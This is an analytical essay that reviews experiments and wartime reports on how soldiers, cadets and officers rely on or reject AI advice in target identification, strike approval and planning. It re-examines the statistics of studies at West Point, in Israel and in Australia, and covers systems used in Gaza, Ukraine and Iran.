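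The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could always work out the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was correct. A second analysis counts only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI. It gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The smaller denominator explains nearly all of the increase. If the AI was wrong in about half the trials, cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials (7.8%), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18.0%).

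The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 errors. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

The adjusted rates still understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, because they apparently include trials in which the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's, a wider gap than in the adjusted rates. Time pressure probably made first answers less accurate, which would raise both figures.

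Kahn and colleagues also report two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The summary tables give 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The paper does not explain the difference, so figures from one set shouldn't be compared with figures from the other. In both sets, cadets switched about two-fifths less often than the public.

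Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The public hardly responded to either distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability.

Paying attention to how an adviser is described is a good habit if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the cadets gained nothing from it. An officer with this habit could be more vulnerable than a member of the public to a supplier that exaggerates its test results. The cadets also responded almost equally to advice from humans and machines, which gives little support to the idea that people are especially inclined to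 follow AI advice. This suggests that a ban on AI advice would protect cadets from bad recommendations only if human analysts made fewer of them.

### Did both groups reject almost half of the correct advice?

Accidents have resulted both from relying too much on a machine and from rejecting its output. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and partly because crews routinely defaulted to its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

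Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's in the aircraft test. They infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These figures probably include many people who did not reject any AI advice. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind. The reported total is 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the reported total is 516. The analysis therefore seems to cover every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would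 count as averse to algorithms.

The counts suggest the same thing. If the AI was right in about half the trials, both groups "rejected" about 90% of its correct advice, which is plausible only if many participants had already given the correct answer.

Despite their similar rates, the groups could differ greatly in how often they reject correct advice after a mistake. In an invented example, two groups each receive correct advice 100 times. The skilled group is right at first 80 times and keeps 10 of its 20 wrong answers. The unskilled group is right at first 50 times and keeps 40 of its 50 wrong answers. Both groups keep their first answer 90 times, but the skilled group keeps half of its wrong answers and the unskilled group keeps four-fifths.

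Even people who really do refuse AI advice may not distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it, and Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with better practice scores switched less fits that explanation. Such confidence can be misplaced. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. An overconfident officer would resist correct advice as well as wrong advice, but would still do well on a test that measured only automation bias.

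### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think the West Point cadets' military and AI education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned the training at random or tested the cadets before and after it, and the two groups differed in several other ways. The press drew a firmer conclusion from the results, as in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

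The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn theorize that even a little experience with AI changes how people respond to its advice, so three more years of exposure could matter. The public sample also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and the adjusted comparison did not account for nationality. Comparing the cadets with young Americans alone would have been a closer match.

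The cadets were also much better at the task. The adjustment for practice scores is meant to account for this, and the gap remained after it. However, five questions with two possible answers each measure skill poorly, because someone guessing would get at least four right almost one time in five. Some of the cadets' resistance to bad advice may therefore come from recognising aircraft better.

Motivation could also explain part of the gap. Cadets expect to make such decisions in their careers, whereas anonymous survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of automation bias, nine of which found it. Many of those nine used online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. This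 is encouraging for armed forces, whose analysts do have a stake, but the difference may reflect expertise and motivation as much as training in AI.

One result in the West Point paper counts against the idea that AI education in particular protected the cadets from following wrong advice. In the adjusted comparison, which took group into account, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. If AI education had protected the cadets, one might expect AI knowledge to have helped within each group too. The analysis tested only for a straight-line effect, though, so it could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found.

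Choosing by lottery which cadets get the training would distinguish between these explanations. Even if the training clearly worked for cadets, it might not work for the rest of the armed forces. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### When the software answers first

In all three experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Raees and Papangelis found the same sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Researchers use it because they need the first answer to measure reliance, but committing to an answer also makes people examine the evidence. The analyst at the river crossing sees the software's ranking before forming any view of the barn. People may follow wrong advice more often in that situation, and researchers could not detect this with the usual measure because there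 is no first answer to compare.

The aircraft test also could not detect errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice made anyone less alert.

Real systems also don't make their mistakes at random. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of an AI. When the AI's training data contained too many cases of dengue fever, people found it harder to judge when to rely on it. A detector trained on footage with too many launchers could cause a similar problem.

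A system accurate enough to use in war should be wrong far less than half the time, which may make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Fewer mistakes may still get through overall. For example, if a system gives wrong advice on 50 of 100 targets and reviewers follow 8% of that advice, four mistakes get through. If a better system is wrong on five targets and reviewers follow 40% of its wrong advice, two get through.

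## Are soldiers more willing to strike or shoot when AI advises it?

An officer may accept the software's identification of a target and still refuse to attack it, so two experiments with military personnel tested the decision to use force. In Israel, participants approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from human officers. In Australia, AI labels on a video made no detectable difference to whether trainee officers shot the person in it.

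### Strike approvals in Israel

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because AI has flaws and it is unclear who answers for its mistakes.

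*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study "with clear limitations".

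The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". That means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it need not be large. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives its size. In a sample of 2,015, a difference of less than ten percentage points could be statistically significant.

### Does a lower approval rate mean better decisions?

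Officers can approve fewer AI-proposed strikes without getting better at rejecting mistaken targets. Suppose human analysts and an AI system each propose 100 targets, and 10 in each set are mistakes. Officers approve 80 of the analysts' targets and 70 of the AI's. If they reject targets at random, they will approve about 8 of the analysts' mistakes and 7 of the AI's, so the extra caution prevents one wrong strike and nine sound ones. If they use good judgement, the 30 AI targets they reject could include all 10 mistakes, with the same 70% approval rate.

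Officers can also trust an AI system less than they trust their colleagues and still trust it too much. If only 50 of its 100 targets were sound, officers who approved 70 would be over-relying on it, even though they approved 80 of the analysts' targets. If the AI was less accurate than the analysts, approving fewer of its targets would be sensible, not biased. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which recommendations were right, and how often officers approved the right ones and the wrong ones.

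Participants were most cautious about AI when many civilians were at risk, which is encouraging because that is when a mistake does the most harm. But this caution depends on a good estimate of the risk. In Gaza, software has also helped produce those estimates by analysing drone footage and counting phones that connect to nearby masts, according to two people cited in the NZ Herald. If the estimate is too low, the officer has less reason to hesitate. Officers also have to know that a target came from AI to treat it more warily, and the target file may not include that information.

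Caution about each target may not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human-sourced targets and only 60% of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes in the first case and 10,950 in the second. To approve only 90 in the second case, they would have to reject more than 99% of the AI's targets. The real increase would be smaller because armed forces would also need enough aircraft and munitions. Shereshevsky worries that armies' limited capacity to find targets has kept the number of strikes down in the past, and that AI removes this limit even if every strike is lawful.

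### What did explanations change?

The researchers tested "explainable AI" features, which show a user part of the basis for a recommendation. In the second experiment, according to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, each strike scenario came with three pieces of source data. If everyone in that experiment saw the extra data and nobody in the first did, other differences between the experiments, such as who took part, could also have helped close the gap.

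According to the abstract, the features encouraged participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. A smaller gap between AI and human sources doesn't prove this. Explanations can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Suppose a system proposes a strike on a house and cites an intercepted call, a drone image and the location of a suspect's phone. If the suspect has given the phone to a brother, all three pieces of evidence may be accurate and the target still wrong. The display might also omit a fourth source that contradicts the other three. Researchers could test whether explanations help by attaching equally detailed ones to correct and incorrect recommendations and checking whether approvals rise only for the correct ones.

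According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved strikes at higher rates. Whether a recommendation is approved may therefore depend partly on who is on duty.

### The Australian shooting simulation

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra studied a faster and more direct decision in a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each participant played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and carrying a weapon was not enough to show it because civilians in the area were also armed.

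Participants watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In half of them, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or an oddly shaped camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Participants clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run to the end. The correct decision was to shoot the people who produced a weapon and spare the others.

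Some clips had text labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial product that detects and names objects on a screen. The labels were correct in about a third of the clips, incorrect in another third, and absent from the rest. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, which let them control when the supposed AI was wrong.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, give a fuller account of the same experiment. The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on their decisions. The team suspected that people could see too well to need help, so it darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 participants. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect:

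| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but the percentages probably cover both scenes. They average out to participants' accuracy across all clips, which was much higher than their accuracy on the cabin clips.

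### How small an effect could 81 people reveal?

The 81 participants made 972 decisions, or about 324 for each type of label. Accuracy was around 75%, and labels would have had to change it by nine or ten percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the 27 people who saw blurred footage, the change would have had to be about 18 points. These are rough figures, calculated as if every decision were independent. The researchers' statistical model also accounts for differences between the clips, which may make it somewhat more sensitive.

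In the clear footage, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower with incorrect labels than with no labels. The 95% confidence interval, estimated by the same rough method, runs from about ten points lower to about six points higher. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the one at West Point, where cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice.

The model's estimates for the blurred cabin clips show how uncertain the results are. They imply that participants correctly shot a person in uniform with a rifle 87% of the time when the label was wrong and about 70% of the time when there was no label. False labels are unlikely to improve anyone's judgement, so the difference is probably due to chance. But if chance can produce a gap that wide, the study could also miss a harmful effect of similar size.

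The researchers also measured whether decisions were correct, which is slightly different from whether labels made people more willing to shoot. If the mere presence of labels made participants more willing to shoot, they would shoot more armed people and more unarmed ones. Their accuracy would rise in clips of armed people and fall in clips of unarmed people, and the average might barely change.

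### Shots at a person with a camera

The clearest result, which had little to do with AI, came from the cabin scene. Participants shot the person holding the camera about 70% of the time in clear footage and 85% in blurred footage, according to the model's estimates. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not noticeably help.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless see a tendency to hesitate before shooting. They report that, in clear footage, participants were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This contradicts their model, which implies that participants shot about 94% of armed people and nearly 40% of unarmed ones. The figures are consistent if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, almost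 a third of shots in the clear footage were at unarmed people, and participants were too ready to shoot.

Most participants felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and confidence was higher with blurred footage than with clear footage. A reliable label could have prevented many of the shots at the person with the camera, but only if participants had been willing to doubt what they thought they saw.

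Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust what they see over information from an unfamiliar tool. Many participants also reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Dobos and colleagues think this suggests that under-reliance is a real problem. But the labels in this experiment were wrong about as often as they were right, so they were no more informative than a coin toss, and ignoring them was calibrated trust. The results can't show whether the same cadets would ignore a system that was right 95% of the time.

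### Why do some experiments find more deference?

The experiments with operators differ in what participants could check and in how the researchers measured the AI's influence:

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone (Holbrook and colleagues) | Students and adults online | Memory of a photograph seen for under a second | Reversed 58% to 67% of their identifications when the robot disagreed |
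| West Point aircraft test | Cadets | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for 7 or 10 seconds | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Israeli strike approvals (*Black Box Warfare*) | Military personnel | Information about the proposed strike | Approved fewer strikes when the source was AI |
| Australian shooting simulation (Dobos and colleagues) | Trainee officers | About 20 seconds of video | Labels had no detectable effect |

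The ability to check the advice explains much of the difference between the drone experiment and the Australian one. The robot and the labels were both uninformative, but the drone operators could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory, while the gunners could keep looking. The Australians' own reports fit this explanation. With clear footage, 52% said that a correct label had no effect on their decision, compared with 38% when the footage was blurred. This support is weak because their actual decisions did not measurably change.

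An officer who approves a strike from a file is closer to the drone operator than to the gunner. The officer sees a summary of intelligence and usually can't inspect the target in person, which gives some reason to expect that the Israeli participants would defer to the AI. Their results may not contradict this, because the experiments measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people gave way to a machine, while the Israeli team compared deference to a machine with deference to human officers. People could defer to both far too often and still defer to the machine a little less.

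Shereshevsky attributes this to people often being reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. That fits the larger gap for strikes with high collateral damage. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the drone operators were also deciding whether to kill, if only in a simulation.

The consequences of refusing may matter as much. A commander who rejects a strike may leave a launcher free to fire on the ferries, while a participant in an experimental survey loses nothing by rejecting one. The Australian scenario did include a danger to colleagues, and participants shot many unarmed people. The strange camera was probably the main reason, but the wish to protect colleagues may have contributed.

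Time pressure was also weaker than it can be in combat. Several Australian participants found the 20-second clips too slow and felt no urgency. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a harder case in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The commander might approve the strike because there is no time to check it, or refuse for the same reason. Talbert is also concerned that the software influences which options reach the commander, which an experiment can't measure when the researchers choose every target.

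The number of decisions also matters, because trust can build up over time. The Australian session lasted about 20 minutes, and participants saw roughly eight labelled clips. Four of the labels were wrong, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. If the system had made one mistake in 20, about two-thirds of participants would have seen no mistake in eight labels. In real operations, the first mistake may also come late in a long shift, when the operator is tired. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend longer sessions with more complicated scenes and an AI that is right about 80% of the time.

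Nobody in the Australian simulation had a superior who wanted more targets, and the published accounts of the Israeli experiments describe no such pressure. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would at work. The Israeli experiments therefore do not contradict press reports that some Israeli operators approved AI-generated targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. Researchers could study command pressure directly by telling some participants that their commander expects a certain number of approvals, or by making them justify every refusal, and then comparing how many wrong targets they and other participants approve.

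## How do planners and senior officers respond to AI advice?

An officer who writes a plan usually has more time than one who approves a strike, but it is harder to measure whether software has misled the planner. Unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, planning a river crossing may have several good answers and no agreed best one. Few experiments test planning itself, so most of the evidence comes from simplified routing puzzles and from courses in which officers tried out language models.

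### Planning routes with a decision aid

*Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) covers two experiments in which participants chose intelligence-gathering routes for two trucks, on maps of varying difficulty. In the first experiment, each map showed two routes at once, and participants picked the best overall plan. Those who used the decision aid relied more on rules of thumb, which led to better choices. In the second, each map showed one route, and participants chose the best two in sequence. The aid improved their choices directly, and they felt that the task took less effort.

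The lower effort may mean that people had attention to spare for checking the routes, or that they stopped checking them. Workload ratings can't distinguish between the two.

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested how people respond to poor advice. They asked 247 adults online to assign delivery trucks to regions to maximize revenue. On each of four maps, a different "bot" proposed a plan, which participants could revise. The plans earned between 40% and 100% of the maximum possible revenue, and a careful novice could have found the faults.

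Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, but they still scored significantly lower with any of the faulty bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first figure or option they saw. In a hypothetical case, a planner receives a plan worth 40%, sees that it is bad and improves it to 65%, but would have scored 75% without it.

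The experiment does not prove that this happened, because every participant had a bot. Perfect plans could have created the gap by raising scores, without bad plans lowering them. But the participants' corrections seem to have helped little. Participants averaged between 72.5% and 76.9% on the four maps. Someone who approved every plan unchanged would have averaged 70%, if the four bots appeared equally often and their plans were scored in the same way.

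The bots' influence also weakened over the session. On the first two maps, a bot's accuracy explained 3% to 4% of the variation in people's scores, and on the last two it had no statistically significant effect. Trust in the bots fell too, so participants may have begun to do more of the work themselves. People who called themselves familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the bots more and scored lower. They were novices, though, and professional planners might do better.

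### Which planning tasks do officers give to a language model?

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys of the students and the supplier's usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it rated its later answers more highly, though they may have continued because it had already worked well for them.

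Expertise also mattered. An artillery officer was much keener to consult the tool when assigned a job in supply or information than when he worked in his own field. In the final exercise, many students had jobs they knew, and they often found the tool's answers redundant. Students also tended to settle questions by asking each other.

Officers reasonably rely on the tool most for unfamiliar subjects, but those are the subjects where they are least able to catch its mistakes. An artillery officer, for example, may not notice that a supply estimate leaves out fuel for the ferries. Heavy use in mission analysis is also risky, given how much the models in MA-Bench left out of their briefs.

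Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the college, want planning teams to consult AI at set points so that it does not remain a curiosity. But the college did not judge the exercises by the quality of the plans, so the exercises provide little evidence that using the tool more would help teams plan better.

Some units have decided against using AI to develop courses of action, the central planning task. Bell's US Army brigade used AI only for other tasks during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Bell told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that developing courses of action needs a skilled staff, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In earlier experiments with staff from US Army North, language models were also unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Newer models may do better, and some planning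 tools use other kinds of software for routes and distances.

### Two wargames in which officers questioned the software

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI because of what earlier experiments had shown. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for solutions from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the episode delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose.

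This evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge. Teams also cling to flawed plans that a colleague wrote first, and the account does not show that this team would have abandoned a human plan any sooner. In another exercise that month, army strategists drafting a US response to a Chinese cyberattack ended up with a proposal far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so officers do not always stay close to the first option.

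Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College in which officers' doubts led them to change their minds. The officers used a language model to umpire a wargame. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model predicted that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power and reduce the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic.

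When the staff asked why, the model cited the aircraft and artillery supporting the battalion. The staff realised they had assumed this support would have little effect. When they reran the turn, the battalion kept 65% of its strength with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support, and 55% with both weak. The article, written by officers, concludes that the model's logic was sound.

The episode is a good example of review because the staff questioned a result and found a hidden assumption of their own. It is weaker evidence that the 75% figure was right. The repeated runs show that the model's output changed sensibly with its inputs, but the model could still have overestimated the battalion's strength every time. To check for this, the staff would have needed an outside standard, such as results from real battles or a validated simulation.

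When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the model umpire consistently favoured their side. They found the results of a shorter prompt far more realistic, so they recommend short prompts. But a staff that chooses a prompt because its results look realistic may get rulings that match its own expectations even when those are wrong.

### What do senior officers say would earn their trust?

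Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 how far they would trust various AI systems. The colleges educate the people from whom the US military will choose its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an invented system that the US Army uses in a large war against an equally strong enemy. A computer randomly varied nine features of the system:

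- where it operates: on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how much control people keep
- how many civilians it kills
- how many soldiers it saves
- how much it contributes to the mission
- who regulates it
- which other country uses it

The officers rated their trust after each description on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could compare the average rating of highly precise systems with that of less precise ones and expect the other features to balance out. In a summary for the Modern War Institute, he reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers and notes that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

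Officers' average trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest precision to 0.70 at the highest, or from about 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5 on the original scale. Trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust.

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust was 0.31 lower for systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed at most two, a difference nearly three times as large as the one precision made.

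International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Trust averaged 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lushenko emphasises international oversight. The officers seem to have cared much more about whether the system was regulated than about who regulated it.

Officers' trust did not change measurably when they read that China or Russia also used the technology. A few wrote that this made them less confident, and one reasoned that China might have developed ways to counter it. This suggests that a rival's adoption of a system cannot replace evidence that it works. It does not refute the argument from competition, since an officer could want a system because China has one without trusting it more.

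Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. However, the scenario officers read was about a "new AI-enabled military technology" used in battle, and did not mention a system that advises commanders. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the figures as attitudes towards AI on the battlefield, because officers might think very differently about software that drafts plans and does not directly kill anyone.

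Miron and colleagues' 2025 survey of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College offers some support for applying the findings more widely. According to Lushenko, the officers weighed largely similar factors when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. They may not have trusted AI to the same degree.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

A survey records stated trust, which is what people report about a system, but not reliance, which is what they do with its output. Lushenko's survey therefore can't settle whether soldiers defer to machines uncritically, although he thinks his results contradict that claim. Participants in the truck experiment also distrusted the worst bot, but they still did worse when they had to correct a faulty plan.

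The survey also told officers how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill. Headquarters staff rarely have such figures, so an officer who would trust only a highly precise system may still rely on an imprecise one. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the strain of a crisis, when tired and anxious people may not act on the standards they endorsed in a classroom.

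Trust can also grow with use. According to Henley, many operators were sceptical when the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment began but grew more confident as they used the software. One lieutenant had doubted that it could handle such complicated planning, but found it easy to use and said it saved time. These are a few opinions in an official press release, from people the Air Force was encouraging to use the tools.

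The operators may have had good reason to trust the software, since the best tool in that experiment produced far more workable plans than people did. But officers can see at once that a tool is fast and easy to use, while its mistakes may appear only when somebody carries out the plan. If their trust comes mainly from convenience, they will come to trust a bad planning tool too. Researchers could test this by giving operators tools of different accuracy and recording how much they say they trust each tool and what they change in its plans.

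### Can advice shape a plan that the staff rejects?

Suppose the staff at the river ask the software for ways to cross, and it offers four versions of a ferry crossing. The staff reject three and rewrite the fourth. The officers would appear from the record to have used their judgement, but they may never have considered the northern bridge. Advice can narrow the options that staff consider in several ways, and researchers have tested some of these much more than others.

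The first option proposed can anchor the discussion. Frame and colleagues came closest to testing this, but their participants were not officers and all of them planned with a bot. The War College wargame is an example of anchoring among real officers, but it had no comparison group. Anchoring may be stronger in a headquarters than in the truck task, because officers who have spent hours improving a plan and have briefed it to a general have more reason to defend it.

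The list can also determine what people consider. In the exercise on the Chinese cyberattack, neither the students' proposals nor the model's suggestions included Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way such models reason, and argue that no amount of prompting can produce insights beyond a model's limits. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. Asking the model directly what the proposal had missed might have brought it up. It is also unclear whether the software caused the omission, since the exercise's leader said that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news. But a team may search less carefully for gaps in its own work if it expects the software to find them.

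None of these studies measured whether staffs that receive ready-made options stop producing their own. Researchers could test this by giving several staffs the same problem and having some write their own courses of action before seeing the software's, while others see the software's first. The software's list would leave out one strong option, such as the northern bridge. The researchers would count how many staffs in each group found it and measure how much their other options differed. The order might matter a lot, because a staff that has already written three plans can use the software's list to look for a fourth.

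Such a test should let officers talk to one another. The Marine students often asked a colleague when they could have asked the software, and a colleague may disagree or raise something nobody asked about. If officers can get answers faster alone with software, they could have fewer of those conversations, even if they reject every plan the software proposes.

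## What happened to human review in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran?

Experiments that measure how often people follow wrong advice cannot recreate months of war under a commander who wants more targets. Wartime accounts describe those conditions but almost never include error rates. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that people without privileged access struggle to identify the part a system played in any particular attack.

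Most public knowledge of human review in these wars comes from officials, anonymous insiders and named experts. Officials have to answer for what they say, but they tend to describe the rules more than the practice, and they want the tools to look good. Anonymous insiders can describe the practice, but readers can't check who they are or what they saw. Named experts are easy to question, but few have watched anyone approve a strike.

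| War | Main systems | What the systems recommend | Who reviews the output | Main evidence about the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | The Gospel, Lavender | Buildings and equipment (the Gospel), individual men (Lavender) | Intelligence analysts and officers | Six anonymous officers, an army denial, military records that journalists saw |
| Ukraine | Delta and linked software | Positions of vehicles and troops | Drone crews, staff and commanders | Statements by the ministry and suppliers |
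| Iran | Maven, with Claude | Points of interest and ranked targets | US intelligence officers and commanders | Official statements, anonymous officials, an unpublished inquiry |

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used different systems for places and people. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to the enemy and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender is a database that rates how likely a man is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

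Aviv Kohavi, who led Israel's army until 2023, has said that once its target division had the Gospel, it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from 50 a year. By his account, the army attacked half of them, which would be about 550 targets over the 11-day war. By another account, the Gospel produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. Kohavi may have been counting everything the division produced, with or without the software.

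The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, studied the 2021 war and found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence they rejected. As a result, their rejections did nothing to improve the software, though they could have revealed a lot about its mistakes. The institute's vice-president hoped the army had since corrected this.

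By December 2023 the army said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza and was hitting as many as 250 a day. It was unclear how many of these the Gospel had proposed.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Most of the evidence about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that shared the testimony with the Guardian in 2024. They said Lavender had at one point listed 37,000 men. The army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90% accurate. One officer recalled spending "20 seconds for each target" and approving dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". According to +972, officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

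At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it were listed by mistake. Confirming that the target was male would catch few of these mistakes, because the software could easily pick the wrong man, such as someone who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

The army called some of the claims baseless. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is a terrorist, that the database only cross-references intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Even with such a directive, an officer could approve a name in 20 seconds, so the denial does not rule out the officers' account. But the army and the officers contradict each other on what Lavender was for. Six insiders giving the same account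 is stronger evidence than one, though all six spoke to the same journalists. The army has not published approval records that could settle the matter.

### Did officers defer to the software or follow orders?

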